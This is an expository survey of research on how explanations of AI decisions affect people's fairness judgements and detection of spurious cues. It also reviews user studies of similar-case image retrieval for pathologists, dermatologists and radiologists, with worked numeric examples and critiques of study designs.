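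### Which explanations make a decision seem unfair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four ways to explain automated decisions such as refusing a loan:

- Case-based: a nearest-neighbour example, shown with its outcome.
- Sensitivity: a simple counterfactual for each feature.
- Input influence: a feature attribution.
- Demographic: outcome statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation.

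In one case, an insurer denied a driver called Sarah its cheapest premium. The case-based explanation was that Claire, a customer with a similar record, had an accident the following year.

When 65 people saw all four formats for the same decisions, case-based explanations did worst. People considered the process less fair and the factors less appropriate with them than with sensitivity explanations. In a larger experiment, 325 people each saw only one format or no explanation, and the format made little difference. Most real applicants also see only one explanation. In a smaller interview study, a participant objected to comparing an applicant with other people because "he isn't the same person".

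Binns and colleagues invented the decisions and explanations, so there was no real model for people to judge. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained two real models to predict reoffending from the records of defendants in Florida, which have a known racial bias. For the second model, they first processed the records to reduce the bias. The weight that had counted against African American defendants fell from 0.177 to −0.036, while accuracy stayed at about 67%.

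Each of 160 online workers rated the fairness of six predictions from one model, with explanations in one of the four formats. For two of the six defendants, changing only their race would have reversed the first model's prediction.

The workers rated the biased model as less fair overall, and no format was clearly better at revealing this general bias. The formats differed on individual cases. Sensitivity explanations, which could state that a white defendant would have received a different prediction, lowered fairness ratings for the race-dependent cases more than influence explanations did (p = 0.02). Case-based explanations seemed to have a similar effect, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07). They also received slightly lower fairness ratings in general than the influence and demographic formats (p = 0.06 and 0.08).

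Sensitivity and case-based explanations probably had this effect for different reasons. A sensitivity explanation can show that race decided the prediction. A case-based explanation might show that 12 of 22 defendants with identical features reoffended. The race-dependent cases all lay near the boundary between the two predictions, where such groups split almost evenly, and several workers thought a nearly even split was too little evidence for a decision. A case-based explanation could therefore make a borderline case look just as unfair when race made no difference.

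In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the defendants with identical features had the outcome the model predicted. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, cites such contradictions when arguing against case-based explanations. Dodge objects that these explanations show the data around a case but not the model's decision boundary, which sensitivity explanations test directly. This objection is strong for someone checking how a model uses race, but weaker for a loan officer, because neighbours that contradict the AI's answer are a reason to doubt it.

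Fairness ratings also depend on people's views on using race. A third of the workers thought using race was fair or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair than the corrected one.

### Noticing unfairness without correcting it

Even people who recognise that a model is unfair may follow it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their 350 online participants predicted whether borrowers would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Depending on the version, participants and the model saw either the borrower's gender or the borrower's university, with women's colleges acting as a proxy for gender. Some participants also saw a bar chart of feature attributions.

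Each participant first judged ten borrowers. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men, a ratio of 0.67. The table shows how the results changed when participants saw attributions.

| Effect of attributions | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of women whom participants expected to repay on time | −13 points | −7 points |
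| Women's share divided by men's share | −0.13 | −0.10 |

People's decisions became less favourable to women whether the chart included gender or university, but they noticed the bias only when it included gender. Some participants seem to have treated the chart as evidence about the borrower. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

Accuracy rose by two to four percentage points at the same time. The researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid late more often, which meant that people who followed the bias were right more often. Measuring only accuracy would have made these explanations look successful.

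After the first ten borrowers, participants learned that the model had favoured men. Some also learned which universities were women's colleges. Among people who saw attributions in the university version, those who received both pieces of information then made fairer decisions, raising the ratio by 0.16. This did little more than undo the harm from the attributions, since the ratio was only 0.03 higher than among people who had seen neither attributions nor this information, and that difference was not significant.

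Goyal and colleagues did not test counterfactuals. A counterfactual could show directly that the AI would have approved the applicant if they had attended a different college, but the reader would still have to recognise the college as a proxy for gender.

### What a single counterfactual can reveal

If changing only a person's race changes the prediction, the model must use race. The model may still use race if the prediction stays the same, because race may decide very few cases. In the biased reoffending model, changing race would have reversed the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 defendants.

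Suppose a checker thinks a model is equally likely to ignore race or to use it as much as this one did. If changing race makes no difference in one randomly chosen case, the chance that the model uses race falls only from 50% to about 49%. It is still about 39% after 20 such cases, and about 9% after 100. The checker therefore learns almost nothing from one such case but can learn a lot from a systematic search. Anyone who can run the model can do this search by changing race in every file and counting how many answers change.

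A counterfactual that includes a change of race proves that the model uses race, but not that race matters much or that the model treats one group worse overall. Even a tiny weight on race can decide a case very close to the decision boundary. In the corrected reoffending model, the small remaining weight on race favoured African American defendants.

Proxies are harder to find. Suppose the loan model from the first section has no information on gender but also subtracts 1 point from anyone who attended a women's college. An applicant from such a college earns 60,000, has three years in the job and has made one late payment. Her score is 3 + 1.5 − 0.8 − 3 − 1 = −0.3, so the AI recommends refusal. Without the penalty, her score would be 0.7 and the AI would recommend approval.

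The closest counterfactual may still not include her college. With the distance measure used earlier, 0.6 more years in the job (about seven months) would be enough to reverse the refusal, at a distance of 0.3. If a change of college counts as a distance of 1, a program that shows only the smallest change will show her the extra time in the job and leave out the college. A program that tests each feature separately, like the one in the reoffending experiment, would show that changing the college also reverses the refusal.

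For an applicant further from approval, changing only the college would not reverse the decision, so the explanation would not list it as a single change. The original applicant, with an income of 40,000 and two years in the job, would score −1.8 with the penalty and −0.8 without it. The model treats her just as unfairly, but she would be below the threshold either way.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of the women went to a women's college. Without the penalty, the model would approve 60% of every group. With it, the model approves 10 of those 40 women instead of 24, so it approves 46 women and 60 men, a ratio of 0.77. According to Goyal and colleagues, US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

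Changing the college would reverse the refusal for only 14 of the 54 refused women. Someone who reads a few counterfactuals could easily miss the pattern, but comparing approval rates would reveal the gap immediately. The rates do not show what causes the gap, and calculating them requires data on gender. Checkers could therefore compare the groups first and then use counterfactuals to find which features are responsible.

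### Spurious cues that nobody suspects

A checker can test each feature in a loan file because the number is limited, but an image has no such list, so the checker may never think of testing a hospital tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem by adding a cue (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time. This counterfactual test only works for someone who already suspects the cue.

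In one user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues.

Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three explanations. The first was an attribution heatmap. The second showed how strongly the model's answers depended on concepts people had defined in advance, such as floppy ears. The third ranked training images by their estimated influence on the answer. The table gives the median ratings.

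| Explanation | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, sound model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attributions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led uninformed people to clearly reject the faulty models. Among informed people, only those who saw concepts did so. The medians suggest that attributions and concepts helped uninformed people a little, since their median rating was one point lower for the faulty model than for the sound one. With ranked training images, the median was the same for both models. These images may have made people more cautious in general without helping them tell the models apart.

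How people use ranked training images helps explain this result. Suppose a model recognises children's hand X-rays by a hospital tag. The checker may notice this if they choose an X-ray with the tag, because the most influential training images will tend to have it too. But the ranking won't reveal the problem if the chosen X-ray has no tag. In the researchers' computer tests, the faulty models' top-ranked images also came from the correct class more often, which could make these models look more reliable.

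Heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it, so someone checking the model could reject a sound one. None of the attribution methods reliably showed that a model was using background blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a common measure for different types of explanation and argues that some types may reveal spurious cues that nobody knows about in advance. However, the measure is computed and does not test whether people notice the cues.

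### Generated counterfactual images

A generated counterfactual image is a new version of a picture that the model would classify differently. The user compares the two versions to see what changed, without having to suspect a particular cue beforehand. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, produced such images with an invertible network, which can also run backwards and turn its internal numbers into an image:

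1. The network converts the picture into a list of numbers, z.
2. It calculates a score, w·z + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A negative score means one class and a positive score means the other.
3. The program adds a multiple of the weights, α, to the numbers, giving z + αw. This raises the score by α(w·w).
4. The network runs backwards to turn the new numbers into a picture.

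If z is (1, 3), w is (2, −1) and b is 0, the score is 2 − 3 = −1. With α = 0.4, the new numbers are (1.8, 2.6) and the score is 3.6 − 2.6 = 1, so the picture changes class. Several values of α produce a row of pictures that gradually change from one class to the other.

Sixt and colleagues tested these rows on pictures of two imaginary species that differed in leg position. They also made colour and the shape of the body parts correlate with species. The model used all three attributes, while background and posture had no consistent effect on its answers.

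The researchers recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of the 192 who understood the task. One group saw generated counterfactuals. Another saw a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confidently the model assigned them to each species. A third saw example pictures with regions highlighted to show concepts an algorithm had found. Participants then said whether each attribute was relevant to the model. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly.

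| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Plain grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the plain grid (p = 0.44). They helped people find the legs and the colour bias, but they also led more people to think that the background mattered. On average, people with counterfactuals identified 91% of the relevant attributes and wrongly named 25% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 79% and 17% for people with the grid. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people told relevant attributes from irrelevant ones, was therefore about 2.0 with counterfactuals and 1.8 with the grid.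 Much of the difference arose because people with counterfactuals were more willing to call an attribute relevant.

The mistakes about the background arose because its colour in the pictures changed slightly along with the relevant attributes. Of the 21 people who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. A checker who suspects an attribute should therefore change only that attribute and see whether the model's answer changes.

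People who saw concepts did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Concepts worked best in the dog-breed study, but people had defined and named those concepts. In this study, participants had to guess what the regions an algorithm had highlighted meant.

### Physicians checking medical image classifiers

Most image classifiers cannot generate an image from a prediction, so auditors usually need a separate generative model to produce counterfactuals. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this approach to audit five dermatology AI systems. Physicians described in medical terms how the counterfactual images differed. For example, a physician might notice that a mole had become darker, which could be medically relevant, or that the lighting had changed, which should not affect the diagnosis.

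*More than skin deep* (2024), an account from the University of Washington's Allen School, describes the audit as a way to find out where classifiers use clinically significant features and where they go wrong. The physicians were looking for patterns in a model's behaviour, not deciding whether to follow advice about a patient, so a successful audit does not show that the same images would help a dermatologist catch a wrong diagnosis.

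A separate generative model also adds a source of error. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a change in the picture may come from the classifier, from patterns the generative model learned from its training images, or from side effects of the search. If most of the malignant moles in those training images had hairs around them, the generative model might add hairs that have no effect on the classifier's output. The paper proposes a method without a generative model and argues that the most realistic picture is not necessarily the most useful one for an audit.

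Auditors can test their method on a classifier with a known fault, called a positive control. For instance, they might train a classifier to rely on rulers in skin photographs and check whether the audit finds the rulers. If an audit misses a fault that the auditors introduced, its failure to find other faults is weak evidence that there are none. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) uses matched positive controls with five public collections of skin images.

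## Similar-case retrieval for pathologists, dermatologists and radiologists

A physician who is unsure about an image often looks for similar cases in textbooks or on reference websites. Hospital archives hold many more cases, but staff can usually search them only by the words in reports. Similar-case retrieval, which medical researchers call content-based image retrieval, lets the physician search with the image itself. Google's *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology* (2019) compares this to reverse image search on the web.

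The physician submits a whole image or marks a region of it. The system then searches an archive of past patients' images, usually by comparing embeddings, as in the nearest-neighbour searches described earlier. It shows the closest matches with their diagnoses, ideally confirmed by biopsy or follow-up, and often includes reference text.

Searching by region requires a very large index. Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, tested a system whose index holds more than five billion patches from 6,542 chest CT scans. When a radiologist draws a rectangle on a scan, the system estimates the three most likely of 19 lung patterns in that region. It then searches only the patches with those patterns, which takes less than a second.

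A classifier gives the physician a diagnosis to accept or reject. A retrieval system can support the decision without giving an answer. If seven matches have one diagnosis and eight have another, the physician can compare the cases but has no recommendation to follow. This makes overreliance hard to define, and most studies measure only whether the final diagnosis is correct. But if every match has the same diagnosis, the physician may treat it as the system's answer.

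### Pathologists refining a search

SMILY, a Google prototype, searches microscope images of tissue. Cai, Reif and colleagues worked with three pathologists for several months while designing its controls (*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, 2019). The pathologists wanted to see the closest images from several diagnoses so they could check that they had not missed a diagnosis. They also wanted to control which kind of similarity counted, because a feature such as inflammation may be important at one moment and distracting at the next.

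An embedding trained on human judgements of similarity, like the one described earlier, fixes a single notion of similarity in advance. SMILY instead lets the pathologist adjust each search in three ways:

- By region: the pathologist crops part of the image, such as one gland, and the system searches with that part alone.
- By example: the pathologist marks useful matches. The system averages their embeddings and searches again from that point, ignoring the original image.
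- By concept: the pathologist moves a slider for a feature such as fused glands. The system shifts the image's embedding in the direction that separates images with this feature from images without it.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. If the pathologist marks matches at (2, 1) and (4, 3), the next search starts from (3, 2). If the patient's image is at (1, 2) and the direction for fused glands is (1, 0), moving the slider to +0.5 starts the search from (1.5, 2). SMILY's real embeddings have 128 numbers, and about 20 labelled images were enough to find a usable direction.

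The controls made the wanted feature appear more strongly in the search results, as intended. Pathologists rated how strongly it appeared on a seven-point scale, without knowing which results came from a refined search. Refining by region raised the average rating from 2.8 to 5.3, by example from 2.8 to 4.6, and by concept from 2.6 to 5.4.

Twelve other pathologists then each assessed six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. They used SMILY for three and a plain ranked list of matches for the other three. They rated SMILY's matches as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and said it took less effort (2.8 against 3.3). They also trusted it more, rating its capability at 6.0 against 4.7.

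Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the interfaces (p = 0.55), but with only 36 diagnoses per interface, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. It is unclear whether the higher trust was justified. The study also had no group without a search tool, so it does not show whether retrieval itself improved diagnosis.

The pathologists also used the controls to test the algorithm. When surprising matches appeared, they wondered whether the search had gone wrong or had picked up something they had missed. One cropped out a second gland to see whether it was causing the odd results. Changing the search in this way lets pathologists directly separate the system's errors from their own, which a fixed list of examples does not allow.

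The same controls can mislead. Some pathologists felt reassured when each refinement brought more matches with the diagnosis they suspected. But if a pathologist marks several images of grade 4 cancer as examples, the next search starts close to those images and will probably find more grade 4 cancer, whatever the patient has, so the growing agreement partly results from the pathologist's own choices. Cai and colleagues found no sign of worse decisions, but they warn of confirmation bias and suggest that the system could point out diagnoses the user has not explored.

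*Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of image retrieval in radiology, reports that SMILY and other tools have shown similarity search to be feasible in pathology, but that none of them is in widespread use for diagnosis.

### Skin lesions: similar images or probabilities

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and Rinner compared retrieval with other kinds of support from the same AI. Their 302 participants, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, viewed skin lesions in batches of 28. They chose one of seven diagnoses for each lesion, first alone and then with one kind of support. The retrieval display showed the four most similar archive images from each diagnosis.

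| Support | Average time per answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability for each diagnosis | 4.6 s | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| AI's probability that the lesion is malignant | 5.2 s | No improvement |
| Similar images found by the AI | 16.5 s | No improvement |
| Share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | 4.5 s | Improved |

The probabilities and the similar images came from the same network, so the way they were presented probably explains much of the difference. Participants had to compare up to 28 small pictures on a website designed mainly for phones and work out the diagnosis themselves. Over time they enlarged fewer of the pictures, which suggests they had stopped finding them worthwhile.

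Showing a fixed number of images per diagnosis also hid how many of the closest matches belonged to each diagnosis, as did showing one image per species in the bird experiment. Tschandl and Rinner note that another form of retrieval might still help.

The gain from probabilities also does not show that participants could recognise the AI's mistakes, because they would have done about as well by always choosing its most probable diagnosis. Each batch contained equal numbers of the seven diagnoses, and on such a mix the AI alone would be right about 77.7% of the time. In a further test with 155 people, the researchers altered some of the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median gain of 9.5 percentage points became a loss of 6.3, and experts were misled too. The researchers did not repeat this test with similar images, which might have made a false answer easier to notice.

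### Radiologists reading lung and eye scans

Most radiology studies concern interstitial lung diseases, a group of more than 200 disorders that inflame or scar the lungs and often look alike on CT scans. In a 2022 study by Röhrich and colleagues, eight radiologists each read 27 scans without the retrieval system and, about a year later, 27 different scans with it. They could use books and websites both times.

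Average reading time fell from 279 to 222 seconds (about 20%). The researchers report a reduction of 31.3% after adjusting for how often radiologists looked something up. Looking things up takes time, and radiologists did it in 72% of readings with the system but in fewer than half without it. The 20% figure is closer to what a department would notice. Some of the reduction may come from the extra year of practice.

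Radiologists were right in 97 of 216 readings without the system (44.9%) and 100 of 214 with it (46.7%), so accuracy hardly changed. The study's abstract gives 34.7% and 42.2%, which cover only the readings in which radiologists looked something up. In the other readings, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 58.3%. Accuracy could rise more in both groups of readings than overall because radiologists with the system looked things up in more cases. If these additional cases were easier than the other cases with lookups but harder than those without, moving them into the lookup group would raise both averages even if no diagnosis changed.

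Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, tested a Siemens product with two residents and one expert. The residents read 14 scans without the system, then read the same scans with it six weeks later. They were right in 10 of 28 readings (35.7%) without it and 13 of 28 (46.4%) with it. One resident accounted for the whole gain. The abstract gives a larger difference, 35.7% versus 53.6%, but those figures come from different sets of scans.

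With the system, the residents typically spent 54 seconds on the patient's scan instead of 104, and 81 seconds on research instead of 31. The total time did not change significantly. On another 14 scans, for which the residents could choose in both rounds whether to use the system, the time spent on the scan also fell at the second reading, from 88.5 to 70 seconds, so familiarity probably explains part of the drop. The rest may be time the residents spent studying the matches instead of the patient's own images.

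The two residents considered the system relevant in 32 of the 61 readings in which they used it, and the expert in 27 of 28. Böttcher and colleagues had expected residents to benefit most, and suggest that less experienced readers find the matches harder to interpret. The expert did not get better matches. The first match shared a pattern with the marked region in 67% of the expert's cases, compared with about 74% of the residents'. The researchers also counted a search as relevant if it only made the reader more confident, and an expert who already knows the diagnosis may find many matches reassuring. The expert read no scans without the system, so the study cannot show whether finding the system relevant went with better diagnoses.

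An earlier test of the same product found far larger gains. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) asked three medical students and three residents to diagnose 50 scans without the system, then again with it two months later. Several features of the test favoured the second reading. The researchers chose diseases that were in the system's archive, and counted a diagnosis as correct if it was among three guesses. The system also included a textbook and could filter diseases by characteristics such as smoking, so students could find a rare disease in a list even if they had never heard of it.

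Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*, had eight readers diagnose 80 scans before and after seeing the three closest matches. Accuracy rose, and agreement between readers rose from 0.32 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rise in agreement alone would not show better judgement, because readers who all see the same three matches will tend to agree even if the matches are wrong.

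The most convincing evidence comes from scans of the eye socket. In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (2025), Rumberger, Lim and colleagues gave 36 radiologists eight MRI cases each. Each radiologist had the retrieval tool for four cases, and half of the radiologists had it for the first four. They could use their usual reference websites for all eight.

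| Study | Readers | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Same scans read twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students | 30.0% | 85.3% | Yes |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | 60.7% | 93.3% | Yes |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 readers of varied experience | 46.1% | 60.9% | Yes |
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists | 44.9% | 46.7% | No |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | 35.7% | 46.4% | Yes |
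| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 radiologists | 63.2% | 73.6% | No |

The ten-point gain on eye scans was only just significant (p = 0.049), but practice and repeated scans cannot explain it, and reading time stayed the same. Rumberger and colleagues report a larger difference between readings with only the usual references (55.9% correct) and readings with only the retrieval tool (70.6%). That comparison has the same flaw as the headline accuracy figures for lung scans. Without the tool, radiologists did not look anything up in 30% of cases, mostly ones they recognised at once, so the cases left in the comparison were harder.

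With retrieval, accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 eye cases, stayed the same for 18 and fell for nine. In three cases, two of the three radiologists without the tool were right, while none of the three with it were. Groups this small can differ by chance, but we would also expect this pattern if convincing wrong matches sometimes misled radiologists. Overall accuracy does not measure how well radiologists told helpful matches from misleading ones.

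### How matches can mislead

A retrieval system may match images by how they were taken. Baldi, Murace and colleagues (2009), in *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, describe a system that searches an archive of skin lesion images by colour and texture. The comparison works because the clinicians used identical, calibrated cameras. In an archive from several hospitals, the closest matches to a new image could be lesions photographed with the same camera. If one of those hospitals specialised in cancer, an image taken with its camera could bring up many malignant matches for that reason alone.

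The physician can also steer the search towards an irrelevant feature. One pathologist using SMILY kept getting images with a lot of supporting tissue because the examples they had marked contained it. Similarly, a radiologist who marks the wrong part of a lung will get good matches for the wrong pattern.

A search always finds a nearest case, even if the patient's disease is missing from the archive. Choe and colleagues used an archive of four lung diseases, so a patient with a fifth would have matched one of those four. The Siemens system does not cover healthy lungs, so a healthy patient's scan would still bring up diseased ones. Böttcher and colleagues left the healthy scans out when they calculated the accuracy of its matches in the session where residents had to use it. Pogarell's and Rumberger's teams tested only diseases that their archives contained, so their results provide little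 evidence about this danger. A system could reduce the danger by warning the user when even the closest match is unusually dissimilar.

Labels can be wrong too. Baldi's team did not remove lesions that looked clearly benign, because surgery would have been unethical, so the labels for those lesions rest on the clinicians' judgement. If a clinician mistook an early melanoma for a harmless mole, the system could later show it as a benign match for another early melanoma.

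When several matches share a diagnosis, the reader can anchor on it and give too little weight to other possibilities. AuntMinnie's report on the study by Choe's team, *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy*, describes a patient whose three matches all had the same lung disease. The matches were right, and four readers changed a wrong diagnosis to the correct one. Of the four who had already been right, three became more confident. Three wrong matches could have been just as persuasive, as three matching pictures were for the bird experts described earlier.

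### When common diseases crowd out rare ones

The matches also depend on how common each disease is in the archive. The skin-lesion archive contains 288 images of melanoma and 21,155 of ordinary benign moles. Suppose a new lesion has an appearance shared by 10% of the melanoma images and 1% of the benign ones. This appearance is ten times as common among the melanomas, which makes it a strong warning sign. But because the archive has so many more benign images, about 212 of them share the appearance, compared with about 29 melanoma images. Of the 24 closest matches the system displays, only about three would be melanomas on average.

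A developer could balance the archive by including equal numbers of melanoma and benign mole images. The same search would then return about 22 melanomas and two benign moles. These results would look alarming, while the unbalanced archive's results for the same lesion look reassuring.

Which screen is closer to the truth depends on where the physician works. The archive came from routine screening, where the clinicians saw 94 melanomas and 18,160 benign moles, or one melanoma for every 193 moles. Counting only these two diagnoses, the warning sign raises the odds of melanoma from 1 to 193 to 10 to 193, a probability of about 5%. Even the reassuring screen, where melanomas make up 12% of the matches, overstates this probability, because the clinicians took about three photographs of each melanoma and little more than one of each mole. In a specialist clinic that sees one melanoma for every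 four moles, the same sign would raise the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of 71%.

So a physician should not read the share of matches as the patient's risk. Grouping the matches by diagnosis, as SMILY can do, ensures that the rare disease appears, but it removes the evidence in how many matches each diagnosis gets, as in the dermatology experiment. A better display might also state, for example, that the appearance is ten times as common among the archive's melanomas as among its benign moles. The physician could then combine that ratio with what they know about the patient.

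Disease frequency may also have affected the lung results. Choe's team reports clear gains for two diseases, with accuracy rising from 52.4% to 72.8% for one and from 42.9% to 61.6% for the other. These were the two most common diseases in the archive, with 98 and 101 of its 288 patients. The other two diseases had 40 and 49 patients, so there were fewer possible matches for them.

### What keeps retrieval out of the clinic

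According to Spada and colleagues, a major obstacle to similar-case retrieval is the shortage of large archives with verified diagnoses and follow-up. Hospitals also use different scanners and settings, and researchers have no standard measure of whether a match is relevant. Which cases count as similar also depends on the task. A radiologist making a diagnosis cares about the shape of a lesion, while one monitoring treatment cares about how its size has changed. Most systems compare single examinations and cannot search for patients whose disease developed in a similar way.

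The review states that no commercial retrieval system exists for clinical radiology, but both Siemens studies tested a commercially available one. It also states that no system lets clinicians choose the kind of similarity during a search, though SMILY's sliders already let pathologists do this in 2019.

Privacy is harder to protect with a retrieval system than with a classifier, because retrieval shows users images of real patients. Someone might recognise an unnamed patient from a rare finding, and a series of scans over several years makes this easier. Hospitals can train a shared model without exchanging images, but attackers may be able to reconstruct some images from the updates the hospitals send. A shared model would also not let a physician at one hospital see matching cases from another.

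Regulation is unclear too. Spada's team argues that US and European rules mainly fit tools with a yes-or-no output, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Regulators can count how often such an answer is wrong, but a ranked list of past patients has no single answer to check, and its effect depends on how the physician interprets it. The review therefore calls for trials in several hospitals that follow new patients and measure the effect on diagnosis, before any pilot use in routine care.
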